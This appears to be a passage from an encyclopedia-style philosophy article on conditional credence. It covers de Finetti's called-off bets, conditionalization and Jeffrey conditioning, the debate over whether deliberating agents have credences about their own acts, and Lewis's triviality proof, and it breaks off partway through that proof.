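# Conditional credences about one's own actions: learning, conditionals and decision theory

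## Credence, conditional credence and learning

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The answer depends on what she wants and what she believes, including how likely she thinks an outcome is if she acts in a certain way. For example, a student deciding whether to study for an exam wants to know how likely she is to pass if she studies, and how likely if she does not. The strength of such a belief is a conditional credence. The rules for calculating with conditional credences are old and mostly uncontroversial, but philosophers disagree about what a conditional credence is a belief in, and about what happens to it when the condition is the believer's own act and she starts to learn what she is going to do.

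### Credences about an exam

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most of this literature takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for things to be. For example, the proposition that the student passes is the set of all worlds where she passes. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in taking acts, as well as states of the world, to be sets of worlds, so "she studies" is formally a proposition like any other.

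On the standard view rational credences satisfy the axioms of probability. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives, no credence is below zero, a tautology has credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two credences. The student's credences look like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
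|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Not study | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

She is still deciding between the acts, and the 0.50 at the end of the first row is an act credence, meaning her credence that she will perform a particular one of them.

Decision theorists usually sort a problem into acts, states and outcomes. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the acts are the agent's options, the outcomes are whatever might result from her choice (including everything she cares about in them), and the states are the external circumstances that determine which act would lead to which outcome. One of the textbook's exercises is about a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws a table with "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states, sees that not studying is more fun in both columns, and seems to have a proof that she should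 not study. But states have to be independent of the acts, and whether she passes depends on whether she studies. "The exam has easy questions" would work as a state, since nothing she does will change the questions. Her table also leaves out the fact that passing is more likely if she studies, which is what conditional credences measure.

The conditional credence in B given A, written P(B|A), is the share of her credence in A that lies in worlds where B is true as well:

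P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

By the ratio formula, the student's P(pass|study) is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, and her P(pass|not study) is 0.15/0.50, or 0.3. Her unconditional credence in passing is the average of the two, weighted by her credences in studying and not studying: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

### The called-off bet

The best-known justification for using a ratio of two credences to measure "how likely, if" is based on betting prices. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) identifies a credence with the price the agent thinks right for a ticket. If the student's credence in passing is 0.60, she thinks 60 cents is the right price for a ticket worth $1 if she passes and nothing if she fails, and will buy or sell at that price.

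For conditional credences we need a different sort of ticket, an idea that comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces it to a typescript of 1928. Someone bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, but then does not throw it, so he cannot claim to have won. In lectures at Trieste in 1932–33, de Finetti instead used a bet on team A in a football match, which is void if the match is a draw. The student's called-off bet on passing given studying pays $1 if she studies and passes, pays nothing if she studies and fails, and refunds her money if she does not study. Her conditional credence is the price she thinks right for this ticket.

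Nothing in that description mentions a ratio. The ratio comes in through coherence, de Finetti's word for prices against which nobody can assemble a set of bets that lose money however things turn out. (A set of bets like that is a Dutch book.) Suppose the student has the credences in the table but prices the called-off bet at 0.80. A bookmaker can then offer her three trades, each at a price she accepts as fair:

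1. She sells him the called-off bet for $0.80.
2. She buys, for $0.45, a ticket worth $1 if she studies and passes.
3. She buys, for $0.40, a ticket worth $0.80 if she does not study. (Her credence in not studying is 0.5, and half of $0.80 is $0.40.)

| Her net gain in dollars | Studies, passes | Studies, fails | Does not study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade 1 | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 |
| Trade 2 | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
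| Trade 3 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

She loses five cents in every case, because she paid 85 cents for the second and third tickets and sold the called-off bet for 80 cents. The two tickets together pay exactly what the bet pays: a dollar if she studies and passes, nothing if she studies and fails, and 80 cents if she does not study.

The same reasoning works for any price q. The package that copies the called-off bet costs 0.45 + 0.5q, and she escapes the loss only if q equals that sum, which makes q = 0.9. If the price is above 0.9, the bookmaker reverses the trades. In general q = P(A and B) + q(1 − P(A)), which simplifies to the product rule, P(A and B) = P(B|A) × P(A), a rearrangement of the ratio formula. De Finetti reached the same result by a slightly different route in his Paris lecture, published in 1937. He let the stakes of three bets vary, wrote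 the gain in each of the three cases as a linear equation, and observed that unless the determinant of the system is zero, someone can choose stakes that make all three gains positive. Setting the determinant to zero gives the product rule.

This argument is easy to overinterpret. The student may never meet a bookmaker, and if she does she can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that incoherent prices expose an agent to sure gains as much as to sure losses, depending on which side of the trades she takes. Jeffrey treats the talk of losing money as a way of dramatizing the fact that the agent has put two different values on the same bundle of goods because it was described to her in two ways. This reading seems better because it needs no bookmaker, though it still assumes that her credences show up in what she thinks a ticket is worth.

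Many authors, including Fusco, define conditional credence by the ratio formula. De Finetti objected to this in 1931. He wanted to define conditional credence psychologically and derive the formula from coherence, and he complained that otherwise the product rule would be only a definition in disguise. Jeffrey agrees and gives two examples. Someone with no particular credence that a coin will be tossed can still judge that it has probability 1/2 of landing heads if it is tossed. And one can judge that a point on the Earth's surface has probability 1/2 of being in the western hemisphere given that it is on the equator, although the equator has no area and the ratio is 0/0. Which side is right makes no difference for the exam, but it will matter for an agent who has no credence about whether she will perform an act, or who is already certain that she will not.

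### Learning

According to conditionalization, the usual rule for changing credences, an agent who learns E and nothing stronger should adopt her old P(X|E) as her new credence in any proposition X. Suppose that on Sunday night the student learns only that she has studied. Her credences in the worlds where she did not study drop to zero. Her credences in the other worlds keep their proportions and scale up until they add to 1, so 0.45 becomes 0.9 and 0.05 becomes 0.1. Her new credence in passing is 0.9, the same as her earlier conditional credence in passing given that she studied.

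Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, motivates the rule of conditionalization by generalizing from an example about a pet. A parent is choosing between a green lizard and a red salamander, and a friend who knows this hears that she chose the lizard. The friend says the pet is green, because before the news it was very likely to be green given that it was a lizard.

There is also a betting argument, which the philosopher David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first reported. Suppose the student plans to move to 0.8 instead of 0.9 on learning that she has studied. On Friday the bookmaker sells her the called-off bet at her own price of $0.90 and, for another $0.05, a ticket worth $0.10 if she studies. If she does not study, she gets the $0.90 back but loses the $0.05 she paid for the ticket. If she does study, the called-off bet becomes a plain bet on passing, and the bookmaker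 buys it back at her new price of $0.80. She loses $0.10 on the bet and gains $0.05 on the ticket, so she again loses $0.05 overall.

The argument applies only to plans to depart from conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the bookmaker has to know on Friday how the student will revise her credences, so a student who ends up at 0.8 on Sunday without having planned to has not exposed herself to the bookmaker's strategy. The propositions she might learn must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. If they overlap, a bookmaker can devise a winning strategy even against someone who conditionalizes.

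Horowitz points out that "given E" and "given that I learn E" are different conditions. The difference is usually harmless, but it matters in one of her cases, where the parent has two salamanders to choose from, one red and one spotted, and makes her choice match whatever the friend believes. The friend learns only that the pet is a salamander. Equal credences in red and spotted seem rational. Yet if he judges plans by how accurate his beliefs will be once he has carried them out, becoming certain that the pet is red is a better plan, because the parent will then choose the red one. Horowitz concludes that conditionalizing is a good disposition but a bad plan. Beliefs about one's own future acts may plausibly raise the same problem, since being confident that one will study may well affect whether one does.

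Conditionalization also needs a proposition of which the agent becomes certain, and experience often supplies nothing so definite. On Friday evening the student cancels a dinner and finds her notes, and her credence that she will study rises from 0.5 to 0.8. For changes like this Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, now called Jeffrey conditioning. The agent's credences shift over a partition, here "study" and "not study", and her credences conditional on each cell of the partition stay as they were. Her new credence in any X is then

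new P(X) = old P(X|study) × new P(study) + old P(X|not study) × new P(not study).

In the exam table this multiplies every entry in the "study" row by 1.6 and every entry in the "not study" row by 0.4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Not study and pass | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Not study and fail | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Pass | 0.60 | 0.78 |
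| Pass, given study | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass, given not study | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Study, given pass | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Her credence in passing has gone up by 0.18, although she has learned nothing new about the exam or about how much studying helps. Her two credences in passing conditional on her acts have not changed, a property called rigidity (or invariance). Rigidity holds only in one direction, since the conditional credence in the last row, which swaps the act and the outcome, changes a good deal. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which the new credence in studying is 1.

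Rigidity holds in only some cases of learning. If the student's credence that she will study rises because she hears that this year's exam is very hard, her credence in passing given that she studies should fall too, and using the old 0.9 in Jeffrey's formula would give the wrong answer. Jeffrey did not regard rigidity as a strict requirement on rational belief change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a betting strategy against people who adopt a conflicting rule in advance, but again it does not work against someone whose conditional credences simply change. Jeffrey left open the question of when it is reasonable to assume rigidity.

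### Learning that she studied, and making her study

Using a conditional credence means supposing something, which we can do in two ways. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2022) labels them by grammatical mood. In indicative supposition, we ask what to expect on learning that A is true. In subjunctive supposition, we ask how things would be if A were true, as though a small intervention had made it true and left everything that doesn't depend on A unchanged. Conditional credence is the standard model of indicative supposition. In work published posthumously in 1763, Thomas Bayes already wrote of the probability of a second event "on the supposition the first happens".

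Fusco gives an everyday example in which the two differ. If I learn that the watch on my wrist is a Rolex and not a Timex, I have good evidence that I am rich, because most people who own a Rolex are rich. If I buy a Rolex, I become poorer. So my credence that I am rich goes up on the first supposition and down on the second.

The same could be true of the exam, and we cannot tell from the four numbers in the table whether it is. Studying may teach the student what she needs, or it may teach her nothing, and 0.9 may be so far above 0.3 only because diligent people both study at weekends and pass exams. In the second case, learning that she has studied should still raise her credence in passing to 0.9. But if she is certain that studying has no effect on the result, her credence in passing stays at 0.60 on the subjunctive supposition that she studies. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes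 by conditional credences, such as the 0.9, while causal decision theory weights them by credences on a subjunctive supposition, such as the 0.60. The usual formal model of the latter is a rule called imaging.

Apart from the 0.9, the student's credences are all credences in propositions. Her credence that she passes is 0.60, her credence that she studies and passes is 0.45, and each is the total for some set of cells in the table. No set of cells adds up to 0.9. Logicians often read "if she studies, she passes" as false only if she studies and fails. Read that way, it covers three cells and has credence 0.95, because it counts every world where she does not study as a success, whereas de Finetti's bet is off in those worlds. A finer division of the worlds might still contain a proposition that fits, but Jeffrey thinks it is a mistake to look for one. He treats the bar in P(B|A) as a typographical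 variant of a comma, which separates two propositions without joining them into a third. For what goes wrong otherwise, he cites a proof by Lewis, the first of the so-called triviality results. But people do say "if I study, I'll pass" and believe it to a greater or lesser degree, and that degree looks very much like 0.9, so there is still a question whether a conditional credence is a credence in some proposition.

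## Whether a deliberating agent has credences about her own acts

The student's 0.9 came from dividing 0.45 by 0.50, her credence that she will study. Some philosophers think she has no such credence while she is still making up her mind. If they are right, the ratio formula has nothing to divide by just when she needs the answer, and her conditional credence that she will pass must be something other than a ratio.

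The best-known defenders of this view are Wolfgang Spohn, who argued for it in 1977, and Isaac Levi, whose slogan for it is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not assign credence 0 or 1 to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no credence at all. Many people, including Jeffrey, accept the weak thesis, because someone who is already certain what she will do seems to have nothing left to decide. The strong thesis is much more controversial, and accepting it would mean removing the 0.50 from the exam table.

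The strong thesis would also rule out credences about things other than acts. Both sides agree that the student can keep her conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.3. But if she also has a credence of 0.60 in passing, the three numbers determine her act credence: (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. So a defender of the strong thesis has to deny that she has any credence in passing, or in anything else that she thinks depends on her choice. Spohn and Levi accept this. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, finds it hard to believe. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, sure that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can have no credence that she will worry.

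### Betting on one's own act

Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's betting argument like this:

1. If the student has a credence that she will study, it is her fair betting rate, the ratio of price to prize at which she would either buy or sell a ticket on her studying.
2. Whether she buys such a ticket depends only on how much she would gain by winning (the prize minus the price), because she can make sure of winning by studying.
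3. So no ratio of price to prize is her fair betting rate, and she has no credence that she will study.

Suppose an agent would rather not study, and it would take more than $4 to change her mind. A ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she studies would gain her $5, so she buys it and studies. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 if she studies has the same ratio of price to payout, but it would gain her only $2, so she turns it down.

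Rabinowicz objects that the second premise holds only if she is certain that she will study once she has bought the ticket, because otherwise she might lose her $10. She could be certain of this if she were certain that she always does what is best for her, but then she would usually be certain of her choice even without a bet, which the weak thesis rules out. He therefore considers a version where she only thinks it probable that she would buy the ticket and then study. In that case the offer makes her more confident that she will study, so her response to it cannot measure how confident she was before.

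This version of the argument would also rule out credences about future acts, because a bet today on an act next month also creates an incentive. Levi thinks that we can have such credences, and Spohn later came to agree. One way to defend them is to imagine that the agent forgets the bet as soon as she has made it, so that it can't influence her later choice. This defence doesn't extend to the act she is choosing now, because she has no time to forget the bet.

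Levi has a different betting argument, which treats the bet and the act as a single choice. Suppose the student would, on balance, rather study, and someone offers her a ticket worth $1 if she does. She can now study or not, with or without the ticket. If the ticket costs 99 cents, buying it and studying leaves her a cent better off than studying without it. Even at $1 she loses nothing. So her betting rate for studying is 1, and if betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will study. By the weak thesis, not studying is no longer an option for her. The same reasoning works for any choice, so the only options an agent ever has are the best ones, and no principle of rational choice could rule out any of her options. Levi thinks we should give up act credences rather than accept that.

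Rabinowicz replies that being willing to buy the ticket and study is different from being willing to buy the ticket. A motorist stuck behind a slow van may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that if buying the ticket and studying is really an option for the student, she is certain that she will do both if she chooses to. If she is unsure, then studying is not under her control and she is not deliberating about it. He also says his claim is that she cannot use act credences to calculate expected values, and that he never meant to show they are incoherent.

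Levi seems to be right that the student in his scenario has nothing to doubt. But then the price of $1 reflects only that she prefers to study and can do so. Levi himself says that such a betting rate does not reveal a degree of belief, so it is hard to see how it could show that she has none. Hájek gives a good example of a bet that interferes with the event being bet on. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake until five in the morning trying to, and his confidence would collapse. Nobody would conclude from this that he had no credence before the bet.

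Hájek also denies that if the student is rational, she must be certain what she will do. She may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is sure she will, she may not yet know which choice is rational, since people usually deliberate to find that out.

Rabinowicz describes one arrangement that could measure an act credence without changing it. The student agrees to a price for a ticket that pays $1 if she studies, and the other party tells her only afterwards whether she has to buy or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no reason either to study or not to. With a credence of 0.5, she would expect to lose money as a buyer at any price above 50 cents and as a seller at any price below it, so 50 cents is the only price that avoids an expected loss in both cases. Rabinowicz admits that people hardly ever know so little about what the other party will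 ask for. The example is still useful because it gives an act credence a connection with betting, though a remote one.

### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn's other argument is about what credences are for, and doesn't rely on bets. He thinks it explains why the strong thesis is so intuitive. To decide whether to study, the student needs to know how likely she is to pass if she does and if she doesn't, and how much she cares about passing and about a free weekend. The calculation doesn't use her credence that she will study. We attribute credences to people to explain their choices and preferences, and a credence that she will study explains neither, so Spohn sees no sense in attributing it to her.

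The last step is open to an obvious objection. Hájek quotes the philosopher Edward Elliott, who points out that on the orthodox view, how much we value events outside our control is irrelevant to our decisions. It doesn't follow that we don't care about those events. Hájek also denies that act credences are always useless. In causal decision theory, for example, an agent needs credences about what depends causally on what. If she thinks these facts are correlated with her choice, she can't have those credences without act credences. Other theories treat deliberation as a series of changes in act credences.

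Rabinowicz suggests a more modest use for an agent's credences about her own acts. If an option looks unattractive and she thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can avoid spending long on it. Spohn told him in correspondence that this confuses decision theory with a theory of how people deliberate. The objection is partly fair, but the strong thesis is supposed to be about agents who deliberate.

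The strong thesis also implies puzzling changes in credence. On Thursday the student may have good evidence about whether she will study at the weekend, and a credence based on it. When she starts deliberating on Friday, she gets no evidence against that credence, yet on the strong thesis she loses it and regains one only when she has decided. Hájek objects that neither change happens by conditionalization.

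Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent confident, but she has not yet arrived at a new number. This is a good answer to the charge that gaps as such are a disaster for probability theory. However, Marple's old number is out of date because she has found new evidence, and the student hasn't found any.

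Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, accepts Spohn's point in part. He agrees that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying them, and that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks we need these beliefs to explain what causes people to act. Levi's position is closer to Joyce's than one might expect. Levi allows that a deliberating agent could have act credences but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon", while Joyce calls them a kind of epiphenomena that are tied to things that explain action.

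### Freedom and prediction

Many people who like the strong thesis do so because they think that predicting one's own choice is incompatible with being free to make it. Hájek finds a fairly precise version of this thought in the work of the philosopher Jennie Louise, who discusses it without quite endorsing it:

1. In deliberating about what to do, I assume that I am an agent who can act for reasons.
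2. In predicting what I will do, I assume that I am an object moved by forces outside my control.
3. So if I do both at once, I contradict myself.

Hájek denies the second premise. A friend can predict what the student will do by imagining herself in the student's place, without treating the student as an object. In Huw Price's version of the argument, a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek thinks she usually has more evidence than anyone else. Like her friends, the student knows what she did before other exams, but she can also notice a slight inclination towards her desk that nobody else can see.

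Joyce has a more interesting account, on which beliefs about one's own acts are part of being free. Suppose the student thinks that whether she studies is up to her. Then she believes that deciding to study would cause her to study, so any evidence that she will study must be evidence about what she will decide. Under the right conditions, her beliefs about her decision are self-fulfilling. If she becomes confident that she is deciding to study, her confidence is evidence that she is. It rises as studying comes to look better than the alternative, and when it reaches certainty she has made her decision. She has evidence for her beliefs at every stage, although she may ignore what her record would lead an observer to expect.

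In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that examples like ordering wine make Hájek's task too easy. She takes two harder cases from Berislav Marušić. In the first, someone is thinking of running a marathon and knows that she has kept only 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. In the second, she is sure to keep training but has a 30 per cent chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But Vavova thinks the runner should not treat the two numbers alike when she decides what to do, because keeping up the training is up to her and winning the lottery is not. Treating them alike could also be harmful, because someone who sees giving up as bad luck is more likely to give up.

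This is a fair criticism of Hájek, but, as Vavova recognizes, it gives little support to the strong thesis. A smoker who wants to quit needs to know how often people fail, or he will try without help. Vavova thinks that deliberation "complicates" prediction. The runner would still have a credence, but perhaps it should differ from the 30 per cent, which would break the usual rule that credences follow known chances, or perhaps it should stay at 30 per cent and she should hold it less firmly.

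Liu and Price (2019) say in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that much of this dispute is about words. Joyce counts a growing intention to study as a partial belief that one will. Levi, like Frank Ramsey, keeps the word "belief" for states that answer to evidence in the ordinary way, so for him the intention comes first and the belief follows. All three think that an agent deciding whether to study doesn't settle the question by consulting her past record. Liu and Price connect this with a more general fact about the first person. If someone asks the student whether she believes it is raining, she looks at the weather and not into her own mind. In the same way, she answers "will you study?" by thinking about whether to study.

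This seems right about Joyce and Levi. It is less convincing about Hájek, who thinks that an agent's past behaviour supports an ordinary credence about her choice even while she deliberates. Liu and Price would say that such a stored prediction may exist but no longer functions as a credence, just as a phone that predicts its owner's choices from his history is not part of the agent who makes them. We can use "credence" in that way, but we don't seem to have to.

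### Conditional credence without an act credence

We may not need to settle this to understand the student's 0.9. That number stayed the same when her act credence rose from 0.5 to 0.8, so it is natural to think that she could have it with no act credence at all. According to Liu and Price, Ramsey wrote in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p, when one is deciding whether p rather than trying to find out. Hájek disagrees with Ramsey about act credences, but he also prefers to treat conditional credence as basic. If an agent assigns no credence to a proposition G, her credence in G given G should still be 1, and this can't be calculated as a ratio of unconditional credences because she doesn't have the ones it requires.

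Betting prices support this, though the dispute about bets on acts may obscure how. If the called-off bet on passing is priced below 90 cents, the student expects to gain from it if she studies and gets her money back if she doesn't. She therefore has reason to buy it however likely she is to study. Her fair price is 90 cents whether or not she has a credence about studying. But we lose the argument that this price must equal a ratio. To make her lose money for setting a different price, the bookmaker had to sell her a ticket on not studying, which is a bet on her own act.

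Rabinowicz suggests that an agent's credences can simply have gaps in them, as long as there is some way of filling the gaps that satisfies the ratio formula. But the gaps have to be large enough. In the exam table the student's credence that she studied is 0.75 given that she passes and 0.125 given that she fails. If she has those two conditional credences as well as the 0.9 and the 0.3, her act credence a and her credence b in passing have to satisfy two equations:

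a = 0.75b + 0.125(1 − b)

b = 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a)

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.6. So on the strong thesis she may have conditional credences in outcomes given her acts, but not also a full set of conditional credences in her acts given outcomes. Levi accepts this, because he thinks the only credences an agent needs to calculate expected utility are those in outcomes given acts.

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each worked out axioms for conditional probabilities that do not start from unconditional ones. They differ in detail, but there are two main requirements:

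1. For any fixed condition A, the credences given A obey the ordinary axioms of probability, and A itself has credence 1.
2. The credence in "B and C" given A is the credence in B given A, multiplied by the credence in C given "A and B". In symbols, P(B and C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

An unconditional credence is then a credence given a proposition that is true in every world. If we use such a proposition as the condition in the second axiom, with studying for B and passing for C, we get P(study and pass) = P(study) × P(pass|study). When P(study) is above zero, we can divide by it to get the ratio formula.

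The axioms also require conditional credences to be consistent with one another. Suppose that, given that she studies, the student thinks the questions are equally likely to be easy or hard, and that she is certain to pass if they are easy and has a 0.8 chance if they are hard. Then her credence in passing given that she studies has to be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, whatever her credence in studying, as long as it is above zero. If it is zero, the product rule becomes 0 = 0 × P(pass|study), which is true for any value of P(pass|study), so the axioms don't favor 0.9 over 0.1.

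Popper allows any proposition as a condition, including one that is true in every world, so his agent always has an act credence, though it may be zero. In Rényi's original axioms of 1955, the theorist chooses which propositions can be conditions. If the theorist allows "she studies" and "she does not study" but nothing weaker, the student has the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.3 but no act credence, which is what Spohn and Levi need.

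### Certain that she will not study

Suppose passing is worth 10 units to the student and a free weekend is worth 2. If she doesn't study, she can expect 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5. If she studies, she can expect 10 times her credence in passing given that she studies, so she should study only if that credence is above 0.5. This year she has lost most of her notes, and it is only 0.4. She decides not to study and becomes certain that she won't.

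Her credence in studying is now zero, and so is her credence in studying and passing, so their ratio is 0/0. But she decided not to study because her conditional credence in passing if she studies is 0.4. Had it been 0.9, she would be studying. Suppose a second student is just as certain that she won't study and has the same credence of 0.3 in passing, but her conditional credence in passing if she studies is 0.9. Only the second student is making a mistake, although the two students have the same unconditional credences.

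A defender of the ratio formula could answer that both students have stopped deliberating and no longer need the number. This answer is not very satisfying because people often go back over a decision to check it, and Hájek points out that someone who is certain to order the red wine is still able to order the white. The weak thesis also helps less than it seems to. Levi rejects Rabinowicz's wording of it because an option can have credence zero and still be a serious possibility, as can some results of an infinite series of coin tosses. On Levi's version, the agent must regard each option as possible, and the ratio can be 0/0 even for an option she is still considering.

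We could also require that every act have at least a tiny positive credence. Game theorists sometimes allow for a small probability that a player's hand trembles and she does something she did not intend. The ratio is then defined, but it describes the worlds where the student studies by accident. Whether she would pass in those worlds may be a poor guide to whether she would pass if she decided to study.

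### Acts never tried

The axioms leave the number open, so it has to come from somewhere else, usually experience. But experience of one act may be no evidence about another. Suppose the student has taken 20 exams, all without studying, and passed 6 of them. She thinks each act has a fixed long-run pass rate, began by regarding every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and treats the two rates as unrelated. Laplace's rule of succession then gives her credence in passing next time as (passes + 1)/(tries + 2) for each act. This is 7/22, or about 0.32, for not studying, and still 1/2 for studying, which she has never tried.

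With the same values as before, not studying is worth about 5.18 and studying is worth 5, so she doesn't study. Her next result will again be evidence about not studying. The true pass rate for students who study may be 0.9, and she could go years without finding out. If she thought the two rates were related, for example because a pass without studying suggests that the exams are easy, she would learn something about studying from her record, but how much would depend on her prior credences.

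She can study once to see what happens. Suppose she has two exams left. If she studies for the first and passes, her credence in passing given that she studies rises to 2/3, and studying for the second is worth 6.67. If she fails, she goes back to not studying, which is worth 5.18. Her credence in each result is 1/2, so if she studies for the first exam she can expect 5 from it and about 5.92 from the second. That totals 10.92, against 10.36 if she never studies. So she should study for the first exam, even though she would do better not to if it were her last.

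## Why a conditional credence is not credence in an ordinary proposition

The student can keep her conditional credence of 0.9 while her credence in studying changes, and perhaps while she has no credence in studying at all. Around 1970 some philosophers hoped that a conditional credence was simply credence in a proposition, which would make this easy to explain. The student's 0.9 would be her credence in what she expresses when she says "if I study, I'll pass", and she could find evidence for it, doubt it or tell it to a friend, as with any other belief. Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, proved that conditional credences could not be credences in such propositions, on assumptions that most of these philosophers accepted.

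### Ramsey's test and two theses

The hope goes back to a 1929 footnote by Ramsey. He imagines two people arguing about whether q will happen if p does, when both are in doubt about p. They add p hypothetically to what they know, then argue about q. Ramsey says they are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p, and these become void if p turns out false, much like de Finetti's called-off bet. Philosophers now call this procedure Ramsey's test. To decide how strongly to believe "if I study, I'll pass", the student supposes that she studies and asks how likely she is to pass, which gives her 0.9.

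We can't take talk of adding to one's knowledge quite literally. *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne 2015) discusses an example credited to Richmond Thomason. You can be confident that if someone is spying on you, you don't know it. But if you added "someone is spying on me" to your knowledge, you would know it. Russell and Hawthorne therefore prefer to speak of supposing p rather than learning it.

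The test suggests two different claims. Adams' Thesis is that a simple conditional "if A then B", meaning one with no other "if" inside it, is acceptable to the degree P(B|A). Stalnaker's Thesis adds that "if A then B" expresses a proposition whose probability of being true is P(B|A). Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, added a symbol for "if" to a formal language, required the probability of a conditional to equal the conditional probability, and recovered a logic of conditionals from that requirement. Mura (2021), in *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results*, traces the idea back to Ramsey and de Finetti.

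Lewis thought that Adams' Thesis was well established and that Stalnaker's Thesis would be the nicest explanation of it. We usually assert things to the extent that we think they are probably true. So if the sentence "If I study, I'll pass" has a 0.9 probability of being true, we don't need a special theory of why the student finds it 0.9 acceptable.

### The material conditional

The simplest candidate for the proposition is the material conditional, "either she doesn't study or she passes". Its probability is 0.95, which is too high. In general, its probability exceeds P(B|A) by P(not A) × P(not B|A), which here is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

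The error is much larger than 0.05 for other conditionals. "If I study, I'll fail" gets probability 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, although her credence in failing given that she studies is only 0.1. The error also grows as she becomes more confident that she won't study. Once she is certain of that, "if I study, I'll pass" and "if I study, I'll fail" both get probability 1, so she can't use either to check whether she was right not to study.

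No other set of cells from the exam table adds up to 0.9 either. Appiah (2011) makes the general point in *Truth and triviality* that no truth-function of two sentences has a probability equal to the conditional probability.

This rules out the material conditional for Stalnaker's Thesis, but not for Adams' Thesis. In a postscript to his 1976 paper, Lewis adopts the philosopher Frank Jackson's theory that "if A then B" is true whenever the material conditional is true, but "if" also signals that the speaker would still believe the material conditional after learning A. Lewis's example is "Fred will not study, and if he does he still won't pass". The speaker adds the second half for listeners who think that Fred may study after all. Our student has credence 0.95 in the material reading of "if I study, I'll pass", and would have credence 0.9 in it after learning that she studies. Her credence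 in the material reading of "if I study, I'll fail" would fall from 0.55 to 0.1, which explains why she wouldn't say it. On this theory, her credence in what she says is 0.95, and the 0.9 measures how well that belief would hold up if she learned that she studies.

### A finer proposition

A defender of Stalnaker's Thesis can still look for a proposition that divides up the worlds where the student doesn't study. In some of them it might be true that if she studies she passes, and in others false. We can write "study → pass" for this proposition. It should presumably be true wherever she studies and passes, and false wherever she studies and fails. That gives it 0.45. To reach 0.90, it has to be true in worlds that make up another 0.45 of the 0.50 where she doesn't study:

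| | study → pass true | study → pass false |
|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | 0 |
| Study and fail | 0 | 0.05 |
| Not study | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The conditional now has probability 0.9 whether or not she studies. Boylan and Mandelkern point out in *Triviality and Tenability* that, given the assumption about the worlds where she studies, Stalnaker's Thesis is equivalent to requiring that a conditional be probabilistically independent of its antecedent. They add that this makes it unclear why we should expect the thesis to hold in general.

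The student's credence in the proposition in the table, study → pass, still matches her conditional credence after one sort of learning. When her credence in studying rose from 0.5 to 0.8 on Friday evening, her conditional credence in passing stayed at 0.9. Her credence in study → pass would also stay at 0.9, because it is true in nine-tenths of the worlds where she studies and in nine-tenths of those where she doesn't. The two credences can stop matching when someone learns about the result.

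### Lewis's proof

The student will usually know whether she studied before she knows whether she passed, so it is easier to begin with a friend who has the same credences and may hear the result first. The proof has three premises:

- *Fixed proposition*: "if she studies, she passes" expresses one proposition, study → pass, and goes on expressing it when the friend's credences change.
- *Stalnaker's Thesis after learning*: the thesis holds for the friend's present credences and for any credences he could reach by learning, as long as they leave some credence that she studies.
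- *Conditionalization*: the friend learns by conditionalizing, and he could learn that she passed or learn that she failed.

The proof goes like this:

1. P(study → pass) = P(study → pass | pass) × P(pass) + P(study → pass | fail) × P(fail). This is a law of probability for any proposition, so it needs only *Fixed proposition*.
2. If the friend learns that she passed, his new credence in study → pass is P(study → pass | pass). This uses *Conditionalization* and *Fixed proposition*.
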